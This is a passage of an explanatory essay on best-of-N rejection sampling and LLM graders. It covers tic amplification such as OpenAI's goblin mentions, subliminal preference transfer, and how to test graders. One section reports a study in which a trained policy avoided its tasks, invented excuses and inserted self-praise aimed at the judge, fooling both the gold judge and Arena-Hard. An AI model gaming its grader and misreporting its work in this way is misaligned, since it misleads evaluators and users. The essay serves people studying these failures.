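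Both autumn studies used maths problems and reinforcement learning. The condition that the policy must produce a fault and the grader must reward it applies fully to rejection sampling, which can keep a response only if the policy writes it and the grader ranks it first. The studies' timings don't transfer, because they depend on how far each training step moves the policy. The fault would also be harder to notice on a subjective task. Wang could see accuracy fall while acceptance rose, but a developer training on toasts would see only the rising scores.

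### OpenAI's goblins

In the best-documented commercial case, the fault is harmless in any single response. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen it mention goblins and gremlins a few times and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increase didn't seem alarming. OpenAI investigated again when mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

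"Nerdy", a personality that users could choose as a style option, accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions were to use playful language, which explains part of the difference.

OpenAI also examined the reward it had used to train the Nerdy personality. It compared the rewards of reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of responses to the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited, though this figure doesn't measure how strongly it favoured them. So both parts of the condition held, because the instructions encouraged the model to mention creatures and the reward favoured responses that did.

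OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the two words. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

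From these measurements, OpenAI inferred a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses contain a tic, so the model produces the tic more often. Some of its responses then become fine-tuning data, which makes the model even more likely to produce the tic.

There is good evidence for the first half of the loop. The evidence for the second half is that creature words were in the fine-tuning data, but OpenAI didn't publish how many there were, where those examples came from, or how a model behaves when trained without them. GPT-5.5 also started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so it may have picked up some of the habit directly from the reward. The loop is plausible, but we don't know how much of GPT-5.5's habit came through the fine-tuning data.

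OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to Codex, its coding tool.

A careful reader could spot the flattery in the GPT-4o update in one conversation. Repeated mentions of goblins are harder to catch, because a single mention can be charming and a rater who sees one response at a time has no reason to mark it down. The repetition is visible only across many responses, which raters and graders don't normally see together.

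### From 2% to 73% in two rounds

Rejection sampling can produce a similar build-up without any reinforcement learning. Suppose 2% of a policy's retirement toasts compare the retiree to a lighthouse, and the grader always prefers these toasts. Best-of-8 selects one unless all eight candidates lack a lighthouse, so the share of lighthouse toasts in the training data is

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%

If the fine-tuned policy reproduces the frequencies in its training data, 15% of the toasts it generates in the second round mention a lighthouse, as do 73% of the toasts selected from them. After a third round, almost every toast mentions one.

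If a share p of responses has the fault at the start, then after k rounds with N candidates per prompt the share is 1 − (1 − p)^(N^k). Two rounds of best-of-8 therefore apply as much selection pressure as one round of best-of-64, and three rounds as much as one round of best-of-512. A developer who keeps N small to avoid overoptimisation can lose that protection by repeating the process with the same grader.

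Real tics should spread more slowly, mainly because graders rarely have such an absolute preference. A lighthouse may only add a bonus to a toast's score, so a good toast without one can still win. The table shows how the share grows under best-of-8 if scores for each prompt otherwise follow a normal distribution. The bonus is measured in standard deviations of those scores.

| Effect of the tic on the score | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
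|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wins | 2% | 15% | 73% | over 99% |
| Bonus of 1 | 2% | 6% | 17% | 41% |
| Bonus of 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| No effect | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Even the half-point bonus makes the tic six times as common in three rounds. A developer who read 50 selected toasts after the first round would see about two lighthouses and probably wouldn't be concerned.

Fine-tuning also doesn't reproduce the training data exactly. In the AlpacaFarm experiment described earlier, most of the improvement from best-of-N did not carry over to the fine-tuned policy. If fine-tuning moved the lighthouse rate only a quarter of the way from 2% to 15%, the second round would start at about 5%. Even a grader that always preferred lighthouses would then select them only 35% of the time. Mixing in other training data would slow the growth further.

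The tic may also be concentrated in certain prompts. If lighthouses appear only in toasts for sailors, who make up a tenth of the retirees, an overall rate of 2% means that 20% of the sailors' toasts have one. Best-of-8 would then select a lighthouse for 83% of the sailors and none of the others, or 8.3% overall instead of 15%. This limit holds only while the tic is confined to sailors' toasts, and the goblins in OpenAI's models spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

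Very rare faults take several rounds to become common. The patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied appeared in about one response in 9,200 before the researchers planted them. Even if a grader always preferred them, best-of-8 would raise their share to only 0.09% in the first round and 0.7% in the second, then to 5% in the third and 36% in the fourth.

### When the reference judge is misled too

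Developers can watch for such faults by evaluating the policy with a stronger judge that was not used directly in its training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, published in March 2026, shows how this check can fail.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as the "gold" judge, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores, then used them as the reward in reinforcement learning. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. The table shows how closely each one agreed with the gold judge on a test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

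| Judge used for training | Agreement with the gold judge | Did the gold judge also score the trained policies highly? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 0.90 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 0.86 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 0.89 | Yes |

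The agreement scores are close together and don't predict the outcome. Policies exploited the scores of the judge with the highest agreement, while one of the two judges with the lowest agreement led to policies that the gold judge rated highly.

The policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up with nearly perfect scores from their own judge but poor scores from the gold judge. This is the overoptimisation described in the previous section. Larger judges only delayed it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

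One of the policies trained with the last two judges in the table consistently avoided the task in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. It invented reasons for doing so and added text, aimed at the judge, that praised its own response. The gold judge gave these responses high scores, and the researchers couldn't stop it by rewriting its instructions several times. The policies trained with both judges had looked successful before the researchers read the examples.

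This policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also fooled a different judge. It scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Policies trained from two other small models did less well there, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

A likely explanation is that a judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning copies it more closely, including its weaknesses, so a trick that works on the copy also works on the original. This is a problem for any experiment that uses a stronger model to measure true quality, including most of those behind the overoptimisation curves. If the policy exploits a weakness that the grader and the stronger model share, measured quality keeps rising even if true quality doesn't.

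This failure is less likely in ordinary rejection sampling. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policy needed a lot of exploration to find the strategy. Sixteen responses from an untrained policy are very unlikely to include a developed version of it. But many developers sample fine-tuning data from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. If that model has learned such a trick, the grader can select responses that use it in the first round.

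### Loss of variety

Selection can also reduce the variety of a policy's writing without favouring anything a reader would call a fault. In the earlier calculations, dry toasts nearly disappeared because a 60% majority preferred warm ones. Variety can shrink even when the grader has no preference. Suppose one toast in 1,000 is written in verse and the developer selects 500 toasts at random. There is a 61% chance that none of them is in verse, in which case a policy that reproduced its training data exactly would never write a verse toast again.

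Wang's study measured a related kind of narrowing. After 50 steps of training against the 3B judge, the larger policy's randomly sampled answers were correct 23 percentage points more often, but its most likely answers improved by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Most of the apparent progress came from the policy giving its most likely answer more consistently. The same thing happened when the policy was rewarded for true correctness, so a perfect grader wouldn't have prevented it.

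Consistency is useful in maths, but if a toast-writing policy became more consistent, its four candidates would be more alike, so each further round of selection would gain less.

That result comes from reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning has a similar effect. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) sampled 100 solutions to each of a set of school maths problems from a small Gemma model at different points during fine-tuning. The solutions varied less as training went on, until the model put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), a single model's solutions also became significantly less varied over several rounds of fine-tuning, but training several models to write and criticise solutions preserved the variety.

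Most of this evidence is about maths. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites earlier studies that found a similar loss outside reasoning tasks, in both meaning and sentence structure, but it only summarises their results.

*No Model Required* (2026) tracked text quality over six generations of fine-tuning, where the damage appeared mainly as repeated phrases. Filtering the training text with a measure of long-range repetition slowed the decline. By the sixth generation, the filtered text had 42% more distinct three-word sequences than unfiltered text and a 30% larger vocabulary. A filter based on how surprising the individual words were gave no such benefit. After one generation, the standard deviation of its scores had fallen from 2.17 to 0.13, making them too similar to use for choosing which texts to keep.

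These experiments are directly relevant to rejection sampling because they used supervised fine-tuning. But none of them tested best-of-N on subjective prompts, so the rate at which toasts would lose variety is still a guess.

### Tastes that pass from judge to policy

Using related models as judge and policy makes it more likely that the judge will overrate what the policy tends to write, since a model family's judges may overrate the family's own common phrases. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts a format the policy already tends to use. Self-preference is usually described as a scoring error, but here the policy also learns from the scores and becomes even more typical of its family.

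A judge can also transmit a preference unrelated to the text it scores, an effect called subliminal learning. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, using a procedure close to rejection sampling. A Qwen model wrote five continuations for each of many number sequences. The judge was a second copy of the model, with instructions saying it loved cats. For each sequence, the researchers selected the continuation whose probability increased most under those instructions compared with neutral ones. They then fine-tuned the first model on 10,000 of the selected sequences.

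The fine-tuned model then chose cats slightly more often in multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal, although it had trained only on numbers. Lions and pandas gave similar results. Preference for the judge's animal rose by 0.9 for cats, 2.0 for lions and 1.0 for pandas on the researchers' scale, compared with a control model. DPO on the same kind of data had a much larger effect for cats (5.5) and lions (9.5), but a smaller one for pandas (0.3).

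Rejection sampling trains only on the judge's favourite sequences. When Magistrali and colleagues trained a model this way, a second round of fine-tuning strengthened the effect for two of the three animals. It rose from 2.0 to 2.6 for lions and from 1.0 to 1.5 for pandas, but stayed at 0.9 for cats. They conclude that a second round strengthens the effect, but their main measure is the gap between this model and one trained on the judge's least favourite sequences, which grew for all three animals.

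The researchers also designed the selection method to isolate the judge's bias. When they used an ordinary judge that picked the better of two responses, the effect was weaker and often went in the wrong direction. A developer who asks a judge to pick the best toast is using something closer to the ordinary judge.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Their policies wrote numbers or invented words, and a judge built from the same base model scored each response by how probable it found the text. They paired each run with another that differed only in the judge's favourite animal. The policy picked up the judge's preference in 17 of 48 settings. In two settings, they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, and the effect disappeared.

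The transfer was small and seldom changed the policy's actual answers. In the strongest setting, the policy's relative preference for one animal's name over the other differed by about 18% between the two runs. Kim and Choi also tried judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The judge's preference transferred to the policy in some of these settings and changed its answers in a few, but in two settings the policy shifted away from the judge's preference.

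The effect depended on how closely the judge and the policy were related. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 settings they could test with a judge from another family. They also found none with larger judges, even from the policy's own family. These judges' scores still reflected the animal preference, but the preference raised the scores of different responses, which didn't push this policy towards the animal.

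A judge from another model family therefore seems to offer some protection against hidden preferences, at least in small models, but it offers much less against preferences that many judges share. A preference for lighthouses, for example, can spread without a hidden channel because the lighthouse is in the text of the toast, where any judge that favors it can select it.

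## Checking the grader and choosing between human and AI feedback

A grader can do well on an accuracy test and still fill a training set with repetitive responses, such as story after story about lighthouses. To catch this, a developer needs to compare the grader's judgments with people's twice, once before it selects any data and again on the data it has selected. Many developers start with a public benchmark instead, because picking the top grader on a leaderboard takes little effort.

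### What a benchmark score predicts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests graders on 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the grader has to find the one good response among four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Another 102 prompts, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several equally good answers. On these, a grader does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. These prompts are the most relevant to toasts, because a grader with strong, arbitrary preferences among equally good toasts would make the policy repetitive.

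The researchers also checked whether the benchmark predicts how well a grader selects responses. For each task in seven sets, 113 reward models picked the best of 16 responses from one policy. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected responses was 0.87. But six of the seven sets have checkable answers, and a language model judged the seventh. *RM-Bench* (2024) found a similar relationship, but only on code and maths.

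Malik and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, and benchmark scores predicted those results much less well than best-of-16 results. Models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the top scorers barely helped because they came from a different base model than the policy. The best-of-16 correlation held across graders built from many base models, so this mismatch seems to be more of a problem for reinforcement learning than for selection. That is useful for rejection sampling, where a judge from another model family offers some protection against hidden preferences.

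In work with images, a grader's benchmark rank did not predict how well it selected responses. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) had graders pick the best of 16 responses about pictures. They then retrained a grader on the policy's own responses, labelled by automatic checks. The captions it selected mentioned fewer objects that weren't in the picture than the policy's ordinary captions did (a drop of 5.1 points), but its score fell on every benchmark. The retrained grader had learned to recognise this policy's mistakes, an ability that general benchmarks don't measure.

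The closest benchmark for style is *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which uses sets of four responses that differ in formality, length and similar qualities. Each response has a matching prompt that makes it the best choice, much as "Maria hates a fuss" would favour toast C. On writing prompts, the best ordinary reward model picked the right response from 67.7% of pairs but only 45.2% of sets of four.

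Zhou and Li conclude that high accuracy on pairs doesn't necessarily carry over to best-of-N. But most of the drop in accuracy comes from picking among four responses instead of two. The Bradley-Terry conversion used earlier predicts that a grader that is right on 67.7% of pairs will be right on 41% of sets of four. The 11 graders in their main results, averaged over all kinds of prompt, also rank in exactly the same order on both measures. Testing on sets of four gives a more realistic idea of how often a grader will fail, but here it would have led to the same choice of grader.

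More worryingly, Zhou and Li found that rewording a request often changed the rankings. They phrased each request in three ways that meant the same thing, and the best reward model ranked the four responses identically under all three only 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a large language model, was as accurate as that reward model when it ranked all four responses at once, but its rankings matched across the three phrasings only 16% of the time. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so the figures might differ for real users' requests.

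The leading model also changes with the benchmark. On *RewardBench 2*, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 84.1 and the Qwen version 78.4. On sets of four in *RMGAP*, the Qwen version scores 49.2% and the Llama version 46.6%.

### Measuring the selected data directly

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined the data that graders select, using 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness, from 0 to 4. Each grader kept the 30% of responses it scored highest, pooled across all prompts.

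| Selection | Average human rating |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.83 |
| Six reward models | 3.20 to 3.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 3.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 as judge | 3.26 |
| Best possible by these ratings | 3.73 |

The reward models achieved between 41% and 56% of the possible improvement, and the two much newer LLM judges did no better.

A grader's accuracy in comparing responses to the same prompt was a poor guide to how well it made this kind of selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models that differed only in whether they also learned each prompt's average rating. The version that didn't learn the average was slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but people had rated the responses it selected 0.118 points lower. In a separate comparison of nine graders, the set selected by the grader with the best score on the original RewardBench scored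 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best grader's set.

The experiment is also relevant to the earlier problem of comparing a toast's score with a letter's. Pairwise training doesn't constrain each prompt's offset, but subtracting the prompt's average score lowered the average rating of the selected set by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models. The offsets therefore contained useful information about which prompts had good responses. But selecting across prompts changes which kinds of request the training data covers, so the limericks would still be missing. It's also unclear how much any of this affects the final policy. In a preliminary test, the researchers found no difference between policies trained on data selected with and without the subtraction.

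A benchmark can therefore help a developer draw up a shortlist, especially for best-of-N on checkable tasks, but for toasts the developer has to run a test.

### Before selection

The test should use a random sample of the developer's training prompts, sorted by genre, with responses from the policy about to be trained. Testing on human writing or another model's responses can make a grader look better than it is, as the LitBench grader's weaker results on machine-written stories suggest.

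People who resemble the intended readers then compare pairs of responses without seeing the grader's scores. The developer must not use these comparisons to train the grader or to choose the wording of a judge's instructions.

It is useful to test the grader on two sets of pairs. Random pairs measure its accuracy on the policy's ordinary output. Matched pairs, which have similar lengths and no factual errors or broken instructions, test whether it can judge other qualities. Toasts A and B are a good matched pair because they have 36 and 37 words and both meet the request. Toast C has 15 words, so a grader that only favours length will reject it whatever its merits. If a grader is right on 70% of random pairs but 52% of matched ones, it is mostly detecting length and mistakes. It could still remove bad toasts, but it would choose among the good ones almost at random.

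Testing the grader only on pairs can miss rare errors. In the earlier example, the grader overrated one response in 200. A test of 400 random pairs would include only about four such responses, but the grader would often choose one when N is large. The developer should therefore also have the grader rank as many candidates per prompt as it will in use, and have people compare its top choice with a random candidate.

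Rewording some of the prompts, as Zhou and Li did, is easy to add and needs no human labels. Having a second person judge some of the pairs is also worthwhile, because it shows how often people agree with each other. A grader that is right 62% of the time is close to the level of human agreement if people agree 65% of the time, but far below it if they agree 90% of the time.

### How many comparisons are enough

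If a grader is right on a share p of n random pairs, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 comparisons and p near one half, the margin of error is 4.9 percentage points. A grader that scores 65% could have a true score from about 60% to 70%, so the test can't distinguish it from one that scores 68%.

Testing both graders on the same pairs helps, because pairs on which they agree don't affect the difference between them. If they disagree on a share d of pairs, the margin on the difference is about 1.96 × √(d/n). The last column assumes d is 20%.

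| Human comparisons | Margin for one grader | Margin for the difference between two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 8.8 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 2,000 | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 4,000 | 1.5 points | 1.4 points |

The developer would need about 1,700 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 percentage points. Often this isn't worth the trouble, because raising accuracy from 67% to 70% increases the gain from best-of-16 only from about 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations under the normal-distribution assumptions used earlier. If 400 comparisons don't show which of two graders is more accurate, the developer can reasonably choose the cheaper one.

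Results by genre are less certain. Splitting 400 comparisons among five genres leaves 80 in each, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. That sample can show that a grader can't judge limericks at all, but it is too small to rank several graders on them. The formulas also assume independent comparisons, so 400 pairs from 400 prompts give more information than ten pairs from each of 40 prompts.

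The cost is modest for short responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* put the cost of a human-labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70 in 2025, so 400 comparisons would cost $40 to $280, and 1,700 $170 to $1,190. Its annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, and some were researchers on the project, working unpaid. Paying speechwriters, or asking anyone to read two long stories, would cost far more.

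### After selection

Once the grader has selected the data, the developer can compare the kept and rejected responses to the same prompts. A program counts how often each word, phrase and formatting habit appears in each group. Using the same prompts matters because the prompt also affects word choice. For example, toasts for sailors mention the sea whether they are kept or rejected. OpenAI's audit of creature words was a similar check, but it compared rewards instead of kept and rejected responses.

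This can reveal a habit well before a reader would notice it. In the earlier example, a grader's mild preference for lighthouses raised their share from 2% of the policy's toasts to 4% of the kept ones. Across 500 prompts, a program will count about 20 kept toasts with lighthouses, where random selection would give about 10. Chance alone would produce 20 or more only about once in 300 tries. But if the program checks 10,000 words, about 30 could pass the same threshold by chance, so the developer should look for the same words in a second batch of prompts before acting on them.

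Word counts don't show whether a difference is a fault. For example, kept toasts may contain more names and dates because the grader has correctly learned to prefer specific toasts. Someone still has to read examples, which is how researchers discovered the policy that avoided its tasks and praised its own responses.

Length deserves a separate check at several values of N. *BiasReducer* (2026) does this well. It has every grader score the same fixed set of candidates, then records the quality, needless wordiness and average word count of the selected responses at N = 16, 64 and 256. If the word count keeps rising with N while quality doesn't, the grader is selecting for length.

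The most important check is a blind comparison between kept responses and random ones. People see two toasts for the same prompt, one the grader kept and one drawn at random from the same candidates, and choose the better one. If they don't prefer the kept toasts, selecting by score only made the data less varied.

If people prefer the toast the grader kept to a random one in 56% of 400 comparisons, the true figure is probably between 51% and 61%, so the grader helps, but perhaps only slightly. This is a poor way to choose between 16 and 64 candidates, because the difference between two such results has a margin of error of about 7 points. It's better to show people the best-of-16 and best-of-64 toasts side by side. If the 16 candidates come from the same 64, both methods pick the same toast for a quarter of the prompts, and nobody needs to judge those.

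Raters should also see some toasts in batches, such as 20 kept ones beside 20 random ones, so that they can notice repetition.

A second LLM grader can check far more responses than people can, and it should come from a different model family so that it shares fewer of the first one's biases. But agreement between the two is only weak evidence that they are right. Suppose each grader is right on 70% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they are right on 84% of the pairs where they agree. If they are both wrong on 20% of all pairs, that figure drops to 75%, only slightly better than one grader's 70%. LLM judges share many biases, so the lower figure is more realistic for toasts.

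Adding judges doesn't solve this. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work showing that when judges' errors are correlated, a large panel can be equivalent to only a few independent judges. The standard formula for that equivalent number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 32 is equivalent to about three independent judges.

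### Mixing human and AI labels

Disagreement between graders is more useful than agreement because it identifies cases for people to review. In the example with shared errors, the two graders disagree on 20% of pairs. If people label those correctly, total accuracy rises from 70% to 80% for a fifth of the cost of labelling every pair by hand. The remaining errors are all on pairs that both graders get wrong, so people never review them. The developer should therefore also have people label a random sample of the pairs on which the graders agree.

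*Skywork-Reward-V2* used human labels to guide large-scale AI labelling. Its researchers started with 40 million public preference pairs, most of them containing text from language models, and kept 26 million. For the early rounds, language models described what a good response to each prompt needed, and annotators used these descriptions, web searches and other tools to decide which response was better. The researchers then tested a reward model, trained on AI labels, against the human labels. They found unlabelled pairs similar to the ones it got wrong and had language models label them, giving the models up to eight relevant human-labelled examples. They repeated this for eight rounds.

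In the final stage, which covered most of the data and involved no human labelling, the researchers used a reward model trained only on human-verified labels, together with other graders, to decide which of the original labels to trust. Before that, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than half a percent of the pairs kept.

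The researchers also compared several ways of labelling with their verified human labels:

| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The 84% figure is encouraging, but the figure for toasts would probably be lower. Annotators discarded pairs they couldn't judge, and the reference labels were based on the same detailed guidelines that the language models received. The figure therefore measures how well language models can apply a written standard to fairly clear cases.

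Human guidance also improved the finished reward models. After eight rounds, the average benchmark score was 79.0 with human-guided filtering, 74.2 with filtering by language models and a reward model alone, and 72.2 with no filtering. In a smaller test, annotators raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and two responses, by 1.1 points when they also saw the descriptions of what a good response needed, and by 3.2 points when they used the full procedure and tools.

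About three quarters of the pairs were objective. Only 4.1% of the data was creative writing, and 10.9% was requests for advice. But the released 8-billion-parameter model matched 77.3% of about 16,000 choices by Chatbot Arena users, compared with 75.7% for a vote among the language models used in the labelling process. A small reward model can therefore do at least as well as a panel of much larger judges if people guide its training data.

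For planning, the researchers assume costs of $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a guided AI label and $0.01 for a pair in the automatic stage. In their example, they spend half of a $50,000 budget on 50,000 human labels but allocate the other $25,000 twice, which exceeds the budget. They could stay within it by spending $25,000 on the human labels, $12,500 on 250,000 guided AI labels and $12,500 on 1.25 million automatic pairs.

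A developer can get more from a labeling budget by choosing which pairs people compare. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, recommend generating many candidates, which is cheap, and having people label only the most informative pairs. Their method needed fewer labels than common alternatives to train an equally good policy with DPO, including on Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts. This applies only to training data, because a grader's accuracy on specially chosen pairs won't match its accuracy on ordinary ones.

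People can also write the rubric and have an LLM judge apply it. The test comparisons then help improve the rubric. If the judge and people prefer different responses in a pair, the rubric may be missing an item, such as toast B's effect on its listeners. To check how the judge applies the rubric, a person can grade about a hundred responses item by item and compare those grades with the judge's. After each revision, the developer needs new comparisons to test whether the rubric has improved.

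### Correcting biased AI labels

A developer may have human verdicts on 400 pairs and an AI judge's verdicts on 10,000. Treating the AI verdicts as human ones gives a precise answer to the wrong question. A method called prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to correct the AI ones. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets it out, the estimate is

λ × (average AI label on the other pairs) + average of (human label − λ × AI label) on the human-labelled pairs

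where λ sets how much the AI labels count. Suppose the AI judge prefers the kept toast to a random one in 66% of the 10,000 pairs. On the 400 pairs that people also judged, the AI judge prefers it in 68% and people in 56%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 66 + (56 − 68), or 54%. With λ = 0.4, which suits a judge that tracks people only loosely, it is 55.2%. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is badly biased, as long as the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the whole.

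The saving depends on how well the AI labels predict the human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in human labels that the AI labels explain. If both kinds of label are evenly split between the two responses, and the judge agrees with people on a fraction *a* of pairs, R² is (2*a* − 1)².

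| Judge's agreement with people | Reduction in human labels | Labels needed to match 400 human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 384 |
| 70% | 16% | 336 |
| 80% | 36% | 256 |
| 90% | 64% | 144 |

The method therefore saves the least human labeling on tasks where AI feedback is the worst substitute for it. On creative writing, where general LLM judges often agree with experts 50% to 60% of the time, it would save almost none.

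Most versions of the method require the developer to choose which pairs people will label without looking at earlier results, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to ranking models when earlier results do influence the choice. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simpler step, using the scores to organise the human sample. For example, a developer could have people judge some toasts with high scores, some with middling scores and some with low scores, then weight each group by its share of all the toasts. Further correction is worth adding only if it improves the result enough to justify its cost.

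### Choosing by kind of prompt

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests that AI ratings may replace human ones when the quality being measured is well defined and mistakes do little harm. It keeps expert ratings as the standard for normative judgements, such as those about safety or mental health.

| Kind of prompt | Reasons for human feedback | Reasons for AI feedback | How to use both | When not to select by score |
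|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | The intended readers' taste is the target | A judge can apply a style guide cheaply to every response | Train a grader on the readers' labels and let a judge check the guide | The developer wants a range of styles |
| Humour | People know whether they laughed | A judge can remove jokes that ignore the request | A judge removes failures and people choose among the rest | The grader prefers familiar jokes to original ones |
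| Personal advice | The user knows the situation, and specialists know the risks | A judge can check for missing warnings and unwarranted agreement | Specialists write the rubric and review serious cases | Good advice depends on something the user hasn't mentioned |
| Contested values | A representative sample shows how opinion divides | A judge can check whether a response covers each position | People set the standard and a judge checks responses against it | Keeping one winner would remove the minority's answer |
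| Long documents | Specialists notice weak arguments | A judge can read every candidate and check each item | A judge applies the rubric and people read a sample | Every candidate is flawed and editing one would work better |

The evidence is strongest for long documents. Rubrics substantially raised LLM judges' agreement with people on one set of research reports. The advice on humour is mostly inferred from other creative writing, where LLM judges have done poorly and unusual responses are easy to lose.

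For personal advice, the kind of human feedback matters as much as the amount. Rewarding a thumbs-up given straight after the answer favours flattery, as the GPT-4o update suggests. Asking users a month later would show more about whether the advice helped, but few would reply, and how things turned out would also depend on luck.

A developer who doesn't select by score can still remove toasts that break the word limit or get Maria's name wrong, then choose at random among the rest. Where readers split 60/40 between warm and dry toasts, the developer can also match that split by keeping the best warm toast for 60% of the prompts and the best dry one for the rest.
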